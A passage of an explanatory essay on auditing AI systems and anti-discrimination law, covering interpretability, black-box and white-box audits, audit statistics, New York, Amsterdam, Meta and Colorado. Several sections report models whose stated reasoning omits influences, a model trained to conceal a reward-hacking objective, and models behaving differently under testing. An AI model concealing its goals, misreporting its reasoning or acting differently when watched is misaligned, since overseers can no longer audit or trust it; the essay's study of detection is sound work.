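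*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a follow-up from March 2026, examined models' reasoning separately from the answers users see. In its keyword analysis of open-weight models, 87.5 per cent of reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of answers, so the reasoning was much more informative than the answers. The 87.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier figures because the models and counting method were different.

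Counting how often a model mentions a hint is also an imperfect measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a model may mention a hint only in a final check, without the hint having influenced its reasoning, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) depends less on wording. It restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and measures how the final answers change, which can reveal where a hint takes effect even if the text never mentions it.

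These experiments work because the researchers planted the hint and knew what to look for. Someone who asks a chatbot why it rejected her job application does not know which detail to suspect. A plausible explanation that leaves out the decisive detail could be worse for her than no explanation, because it gives her no reason to keep looking.

### What researchers can recover from inside a model

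Researchers with access to a model's parameters can examine its computations directly instead of relying on its text. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so researchers often train a second network to break the model's activity into *features*, patterns that correspond more closely to recognisable concepts. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening that feature made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected its output.

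In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it produced "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

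The same study found that the model gave a false account of its arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and calculated the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a fraction of what the model was doing. It could show that a particular step mattered, but it couldn't rule out other steps. An investigator checking a hiring model for discrimination would want to rule out every hidden use of race, which is much harder than finding one feature that represents race. Partial knowledge can still be useful, as when researchers at OpenAI found a feature that helped explain why narrow training had made models broadly hostile.

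### Opacity and legal proof

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that opacity undermines the tests for intent and causation, two of the most common in American law. Courts decide what people intended by questioning them and reading their emails. A model leaves no such evidence, and even its makers may not be able to predict what it will do.

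Bathaee thinks this opacity defeats several kinds of intent test. Some laws against market manipulation require proof that a trader meant to influence prices, but someone running an opaque trading program may not know what trades it will make. Other tests examine the reasons for a decision, which nobody can do if the reasons are hidden in a network. A constitutional claim of discrimination against a government body requires proof of discriminatory intent, so it might fail at the start.

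Causation is similarly hard to prove. Negligence generally covers only harm of a kind that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Someone challenging a federal agency's software may also have to connect her injury to the agency's improper use of some piece of information, which she can't do if nobody knows how the software used that information.

Bathaee would solve this by making liability depend on how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it. If a company let an opaque program trade on its own, a claimant would have less to prove. He rejects requiring every model to be transparent, because that might prohibit the most capable ones. He also rejects holding makers liable for all harm regardless of fault, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee.

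Bathaee's argument is most convincing for systems that act with little supervision. It applies less well to the lender, whose staff chose the label, the objective and the cut-off, and probably left emails about all three. He accepts that existing tests still work to some extent when software only assists a person. The lender could also foresee that its cut-off would exclude far more of group B, even if it could not say which individuals, and a disparate impact claim would not require proof of intent. But underspecification supports his argument in individual cases. If random starting values determined which 100 people the lender refused, nobody intended or could have predicted those particular refusals.

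### Opaque people and simple models

Human decisions are often opaque too. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that judges had often relied on intuition to decide questions such as whether an offender needs treatment. Judges can explain their decisions, but their explanations may be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned the pair's position, much as the models' reasoning often left out the hint.

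Software is easier to test than a human judge, because an investigator can rerun it with one fact changed but can't make a judge forget a case and decide it again. However, a judge's odd habit affects one courtroom, while a widely used model can apply the same unexplained rule to everyone it assesses. The comparison with people is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect explanations of software, though it does little to justify accepting no explanation at all.

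The other objection is that developers may not need an opaque model. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that simple models are often as accurate on the kinds of records that lenders and courts use. Singh and Castillo found support for this when they compared a simple scoring system, which adds up whole-number points, with a complex model that an outside audit had recommended for the Catalan prisons. They measured accuracy separately for people who reoffended and people who did not, then averaged the two. The simple system scored 70.0 per cent, the complex model 70.7, and the tool the prisons were using 55.3.

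That evidence comes from one prison system with 43 facts about each person, and nobody has found a points system that can write an essay or read an X-ray as well as a large network. Deciding to use a simple model also leaves open which one to use, since all 78 models in the Catalan study were simple. But a prisoner allowed to see the scoring sheet for any of them could add up the points, check the facts behind them and object to a weight that seemed unreasonable, which Loomis could not do.

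## What can an audit of outputs show?

A prisoner can check a points system by hand. When a model is too complicated for that, an auditor can still run it on many cases and count the results. The counts can show that a lender refuses one group far more often than another, even if nobody understands the model, but not where the difference came from. What they show about rare harms depends on how many cases the auditor ran and how she chose them.

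### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors of AI systems often have only *black-box access*, which means they can only submit run-time inputs and read the outputs. *White-box access* also lets them examine the model's parameters and internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to company records such as source code, training data and the results of internal tests. The table applies these kinds of access to the lender and gives training data a separate row.

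| What the auditor can see | What she can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | That the ledger disagrees with the branch's cash receipts, if she can get the receipts | How the finished model treats applicants |
| Other company records | Why the lender chose its label and cut-off, and how it bought the account histories | Whether the model behaves as its developers expected |
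| Black-box access | Whom the model refuses, and which changes to a form alter the result | Why the model learned its rule, and failures that nobody tested for |
| White-box access | Which internal computations affect a prediction, as far as current methods allow | Whether the training data were accurate and lawfully obtained |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor who sees only the training data or the training code cannot tell how the finished system behaves, because the same data and code can produce many different models, a problem called underspecification. Querying the model avoids that problem. It also exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can reuse their tests after the developers rebuild the model.

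Company records are better evidence than outputs are of what the developers chose to do. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen this weighting earlier could have asked Facebook to justify it, but would still have needed the running system to measure its effect on people's feeds.

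Casper and colleagues think that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Their example is a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. An auditor with black-box access could only collect conversations in which it did not pander. With white-box access, she could also train a second program to predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program failed, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander, although its strength would depend on how good the program was.

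These two positions are largely compatible. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, but they doubt that most audits need full access, because nobody could tailor a routine test to the details of every system. Companies also worry that wider access would lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. How much access an auditor needs depends on what they have to find out. Querying a model is enough to measure its refusal rate, but not to rule out a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

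### A disparity without a known cause

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications from each group through the lender's model, which was trained on the faulty ledger. The model approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. She then takes an application from a steady earner who lives outside the district with the missing repayments, and changes only the postcode to one inside it. The predicted chance of repayment falls from 95 to 75 per cent.

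She has found a cause in one sense, because changing the postcode alone changed the result. But she does not know why the model gives the district lower scores. Steady earners there may really repay less often, in which case the refusals are output harm. Or the ledger may be wrong, in which case many of them are data-flaw harm. The training table would contain the same entries either way, so the same training run would produce a model with the same parameters. She therefore could not tell the two cases apart with any number of queries, or even with white-box access.

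Following up the applicants would not settle the matter either, because the lender refuses every steady earner in the district. The auditor could ask the lender to approve some of them at random and wait to see whether they repay, but this would cost the lender money if the ledger was right. Comparing the ledger with the cash receipts would be much cheaper.

### How many cases an auditor needs

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule*, a rough test for unequal effects in hiring. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The *impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher. An employer that selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.8, which just passes.

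The lender's ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, and correcting the ledger would raise it only to 0.5. The rule was written for employment, so it does not determine whether a loan refusal is lawful. Its result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the approval ratio is 0.92, which passes the rule, but the bank refuses people in the second group five times as often.

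A low ratio can also arise by chance. With 100 applicants in each of two groups and a true selection rate of 50 per cent in both, roughly one audit in eight would show a ratio below 0.8. Statisticians guard against such false alarms by fixing a *significance level*, the chance of reporting a difference where none exists. They also choose the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the number of cases needed in each group is about

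n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | About 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | About 1,560 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | About 6,700 |

The last row has the same impact ratio as the first but needs about 17 times as many cases. An employer with a low selection rate may therefore never have enough applicants for the test. Dividing applicants by both sex and race makes each group smaller. It also adds comparisons, and ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

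The result of an audit also depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur describe a requirement as a function g of the model f, where the model complies if g(f) is zero or less. For similar selection rates, the function could be

g(f) = |rate in group 1 − rate in group 2| − η

where η is the largest gap allowed. An auditor who presumes compliance reports a breach only if the evidence rules compliance out. One who presumes a breach clears the company only if the evidence rules a breach out.

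Suppose the selection rates of two groups may differ by up to 10 percentage points, and an employer selects 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. With 100 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be as small as 8.8 points, so an auditor who presumes compliance cannot report a breach. With 400 people in each group, the lower limit rises to 14.4 points, and the auditor can report one. Presuming compliance therefore gives an employer a reason to hand over little data.

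Presuming a breach reverses the incentive, because a fair employer would then want to supply more records, though a small one might not have them. If an employer selects 48 per cent of one group of 100 and 47 per cent of another, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 12.6 points, so the auditor cannot clear the employer. With the same rates and 400 people in each group, the largest plausible gap falls to 6.8 points, and the auditor can clear the employer.

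### When every test comes back clean

An auditor looking for rare harms, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, may run many tests and find nothing. If the chatbot gives harmful advice with probability p, the chance that n random tests all come back clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an audit runs n tests and finds no harmful replies, the highest rate of harm compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, that could mean 3,000 harmful replies daily. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 tests with no harmful replies.

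This calculation is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of its Welsh conversations, and 1 per cent of its conversations are in Welsh. The true rate of harm is then 1 in 10,000. An auditor who runs 300,000 tests in English finds nothing and reports an upper limit of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. Another million English tests would move her limit even further from the true rate.

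The tests must also be independent. If the auditor writes 300 scenarios and has software reword each one a thousand times, she may learn little more than she would from 300 tests, and 300 tests with no harmful replies rule out only harm rates above 1 per cent. She must also be able to recognise harm. If her checkers miss half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Random tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor. Auditors can instead search for inputs that cause failures. White-box access makes this search much more efficient for many systems, because an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and make the changes that bring the output closer to failure. One harmful reply proves that the failure is possible. Even a long search that finds nothing does not justify the 3/n limit, because the inputs were not a random sample.

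### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make black-box statistics a routine part of hiring through its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio.

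Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or was not covered by it, because the law covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

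In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached the department.

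These figures measure compliance with the audit rules, not how many of the tools discriminate. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, following increases in its funding and staff.

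Even an audit that follows every rule can miss a large disparity. When a tool gives candidates scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this ignores the rest of the distribution. If two groups have 100 candidates each, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to the first group, an employer that interviews only the top 20 candidates will interview nobody from the second.

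Auditors also have trouble getting suitable data. The city's rules forbid them to infer a candidate's race or sex, so their figures leave out people who do not state it. If only 300 of 2,000 candidates give their race, the audit of racial disparities covers those 300, who may differ from the rest. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software that helps employers comply with the law, also list the reliability of data among the law's difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

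The rules require enough past data to make an audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify which presumption the auditor should test. Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can only be evidence against the presumption being tested. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies and it really does, she could collect data forever without getting a significant result.

Some auditors go further than the law requires. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) add checks of the company's governance and risk assessment to the ratios. Those checks could reveal a badly chosen label that the ratios would not show.

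### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested one of its own systems much more thoroughly than New York's law requires. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations. The city wanted the system, a model called Smart Check, to identify welfare applications that officials should investigate for error or fraud. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding nationality and gender, and was trained on about 3,400 past investigations.

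In the city's tests, an early version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The developers gave some training examples more weight and others less, which nearly closed the gap. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

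The development tests may have been accurate for the records they used. Those records came from people officials had already decided to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 per cent of people with complicated finances and 10 per cent of everyone else. If 40 per cent of both Dutch and non-Dutch people in the test records have complicated finances, it wrongly flags 18 per cent of each group. If 60 per cent of Dutch applicants and 30 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the pilot have complicated finances, the same model wrongly flags 22 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 16 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants.

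Chance may also have contributed, because the model wrongly flags few people in each group during a short pilot. The published results do not show how much of the reversal came from each cause. If the city had relied only on its development tests, which had gone well, it would have put the model into use.

### Hiring bias that stated reasoning leaves out

A test can also mislead because it is simpler than real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models which candidates to interview. They gave the models the same résumés under different names, which signalled the candidate's race (Black or white) or gender (man or woman). Since nothing else changed, a consistent difference in interview rates must have come from that signal. In every version of the test, they told the models not to discriminate.

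In a simple version of the hiring test, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the study, average gaps reached 12 points.

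The details that mattered would have been hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's details and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought them back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black candidates or women would have missed these gaps.

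The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning for those decisions contained no mention of race or gender either.

White-box access allowed a repair. The researchers recorded the models' internal activity for inputs that signalled each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, u, along which the activity differed by race. During later decisions, they replaced the activity v with

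v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u measures how far the activity lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages for white and Black candidates are 3 and 1, b is 2, and the formula moves every candidate to 2. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1, although the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

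This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description had prompted the bias, but the bias persisted when they deleted the phrases. The audit established a disparity and one of its internal causes, but it did not show which part of training gave the representations this effect or whether the harm began in the training data.

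The experiment also simplified hiring. It covered only two racial groups and two genders, the résumés all came from information technology, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Employers may use other instructions, and developers have since released newer models, so the sizes of these gaps are not reliable estimates for any tool now in use.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

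In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors instead of a commercial system. They gave a language model an objective and trained the model to conceal it. The objective was to get high ratings from *reward models*, the software that rates a model's replies during training, even when this made the replies worse for users.

The researchers made up 52 faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on invented documents about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the remaining five, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a set of separate habits.

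Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model whose objective they did not know. Three teams had white-box access and could search the training data, and all of them identified the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed to identify it.

One failed black-box audit is weak evidence about black-box audits in general, because the teams also differed in skill. The successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so the comparison can't be used to determine how much each contributed. The training data also included documents that openly described the faults. An auditor could find those with a text search, but that would not work for an objective that nobody had written down.

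*AuditBench* (2026) tests a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different tools and did best with black-box tools that used another model to write varied prompts. White-box tools could help, but some that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's investigations, so white-box access seems useful only when auditors know how to use it. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, so Anthropic's four teams may have had a relatively easy target.

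### Behaviour under examination

A system or its owner may behave differently when examined. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Differences between tests and real use can make a system look worse as well as better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests examined how the models responded to obstacles such as warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect on its success rate, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the rate substantially in opposite directions.

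An auditor therefore needs to know whether a model's awareness of being tested makes its results better or worse. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic did not report this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from automated audits, Anthropic's reviewers linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. Without knowing whether those choices were better or worse than usual, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the model more or less than its test results suggest.

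### What a sound report can claim

Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose what the auditor had access to and what she did with it, because readers can't judge an audit without knowing both. The lender's auditor, for example, could report that she had black-box access to the version of the model in use on a given date, and that she ran 1,000 applications from each group, chosen at random from the previous three months. She could report that the model approved 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 64 points. She could add that changing only the postcode lowered some predictions by 20 points.

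That would establish a large disparity for one version of the model and one set of applicants. If the lender retrained the model or began advertising in another city, she would have to repeat the tests. To attribute 200 of group B's refusals to the faulty ledger, she would also need to see the cash receipts and run a model trained on the corrected records.

An auditor can report how many tests she ran, how she chose them, and how common a harm would have to be for those tests to have probably caught it. She can't certify that the model is harmless just because she found no harm. She also can't certify it as fair without saying which measure of fairness she means, since a model that satisfies one measure may fail another.

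## Should law control the inputs or the outputs?

An audit can show that a lender refuses 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, but any remedy depends on the law. Legislators can restrict the data the lender feeds into its model, or hold it responsible for whom the model refuses. They can also require the lender to explain its decisions, or ban the model.

### Four kinds of rule

A *Harvard Law Review* survey, *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), sorted 75 American bills along these lines. Between January 2022 and September 2024, state legislators introduced 62 of them and members of Congress introduced 13. The table gives each method's closest legal analogue and main weakness according to the survey, with the lender as an example.

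| Method | What it could mean for the lender | Legal analogue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | It may not use a model to decide loans | Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault | Stifles innovation |
| Process regulation | It must tell applicants about the model and let them appeal to a person | Due process, the right to a fair procedure | Helps people one at a time and does not establish intent |
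| Input regulation | It may not use race, or proxies such as postcode | Disparate treatment | May protect proxy discrimination |
| Output regulation | It must test the model for unequal refusals, and perhaps correct them | Disparate impact | Often gives unclear guidance, and may be unconstitutional |

Output regulation was the most popular method. Of the 44 bills that expressly aimed to reduce AI bias, about 82 per cent required some form of testing or auditing. Excluding the bills that mainly set up commissions, 94 per cent required it, and three-quarters also regulated process. Only two of the 75 bills restricted inputs.

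An Illinois bill introduced in 2023 would have stopped employers and creditors from using AI that considered race, or zip code as a proxy for race, in certain decisions. The version that passed in August 2024 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it kept a ban on using zip codes as a proxy.

These counts cover bills that legislators proposed, many of which failed, and don't measure which laws work. They also understate how much law applies to inputs. The survey was about discrimination, so its "inputs" are mostly the facts a system may consider about a person, much as in Gillis's work. How developers obtain their training data is largely a matter for privacy and copyright law.

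### Intent and effect

*Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, such as refusing someone a job because she is a woman. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds government bodies, covers little else as the Supreme Court interprets it. Disparate impact comes from statutes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a claim has three steps:

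1. The applicant shows that a practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant wins if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

If we apply the same steps to the lender, its unequal approval rates satisfy the first, and it would answer that its model predicts repayment. For the 200 people refused because of the faulty ledger, the obvious alternative is to correct the ledger, which would improve the predictions and lead the lender to approve more of group B. For the 600 people the lender would refuse even with a corrected model, the obvious alternative is a lower cut-off, but this would mean many more defaults, and a court might well decide that it did not meet the lender's needs.

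A rule about outputs may therefore reach harm from flawed data better than harm from outputs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* cites a related worry from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz that a company that has chosen a legitimate target will usually have little trouble showing business necessity, because a proxy helps its model predict that target.

Input regulation has the opposite problem. A lender whose model does not use race as an input can use the input fallacy as a legal defence, arguing that its refusals could not have been based on race.

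### Rebalancing Meta's advertisements

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over housing advertisements on Facebook. It alleged that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed ads for homes in mostly Black areas to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white areas to white users. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, a program that adjusts the algorithms' results. It could instead have stopped using the algorithms, told users about them or removed race from the training data.

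The system repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with those eligible to see it. Suppose half of the eligible users are women, but women account for only 30 per cent of views so far. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the system changes the ad's bids in later auctions to shrink it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep this gap for sex to 10 points or less in about 92 per cent of housing ads with more than 300 views. For race, the target was 81 per cent.

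Meta does not ask users their race, so the system estimates it statistically. A law that barred Meta from using race as an input would have ruled out this remedy.

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also found that the settlement allowed Meta to level down, which means closing a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the larger group. For example, if 1,000 men and 600 women see an ad for a flat, Meta could balance the audience by showing it to 400 fewer men, and no more women would see it.

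### The constitutional objection

Critics of output rules argue that correcting a racial disparity is itself racial discrimination. They rely mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given 118 firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable if it had used the results.

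In 2023 the Court also ruled, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, that universities may not count race in an applicant's favour. That decision made any use of race harder to defend, even when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

The federal government used the objection against an AI law in April 2026, when it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities. It also objected to the law's exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The first argument, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains it, is that companies would have to distort their models' outputs by race and sex to avoid liability.

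*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* replies with a narrow reading of *Ricci*, in which New Haven's mistake was to take away results that particular firefighters had already earned. The Court expressly allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Testing a model before release looks similar. Even after release, a company could change the model for future applicants only.

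This reply works well for a lender choosing between two equally accurate models, because the lender can pick the one that refuses fewer people in group B and then apply the same rule to everybody. The reply is weaker for Meta's system, which keeps using estimates of race to steer ads while they run. The reply also depends on the Court reading its decisions narrowly, which the 2023 ruling gives little reason to expect.

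The survey also considers a special exemption for AI, on the grounds that people can often detect a model's bias only through its outputs. It favors protecting disparate impact law for everyone, because otherwise an applicant refused by software would have stronger rights than one refused by a prejudiced bank manager.

### The federal retreat and the Workday case

The Supreme Court has not settled the question, but the executive branch has changed its policy. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the federal lending rules. The Department of Housing and Urban Development began doing the same for housing in January 2026.

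Agencies cannot repeal statutes, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so people can still bring those claims themselves. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows it.

In the most closely watched private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed, holding that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she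 let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

A plaintiff who can sue the vendor could have a much easier time proving their case, because a single employer may never have enough applicants for a reliable statistical test. A vendor screening applicants for thousands of employers could have far more.

In June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a Californian company (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

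### Colorado changes its method

Colorado's 2024 AI law was one of the most ambitious attempts to regulate outputs. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. Technology companies warned that the law's burdens would drive business from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

The law never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Federal opposition to such laws continued, and in July a Trump administration proposal still singled out the repealed law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

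The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly regulates process and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lender must tell applicants that it uses an automated system. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information, including the sources of the personal data it used. A refused applicant can correct inaccurate personal data. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision, where this is "commercially reasonable".

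The new law does not require anyone to test for unequal effects. Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide the fault between a system's developer and the company using it. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

The right to correction would do little for a steady earner in the district with the faulty ledger. Everything on her form is accurate. The errors are in other people's repayment records, and the law expressly excludes scores and predictions from correction. A human reviewer might approve her after seeing her payslips, but the model would give the next applicant from that district the same low score.

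Human review may still help indirectly. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests that once a reviewer notices a pattern, the company will find it harder to claim that it had no better alternative. But knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it, so this would not help someone who had to prove intent.

The law excludes advertising, so it would not cover the job ads that Facebook showed to fewer women. Only the attorney general can enforce its requirements, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one full-time employee.

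Business groups nevertheless think the law will be expensive. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear and complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. The missing estimate is a reasonable objection to the rulemaking, but not evidence that the cost is high.

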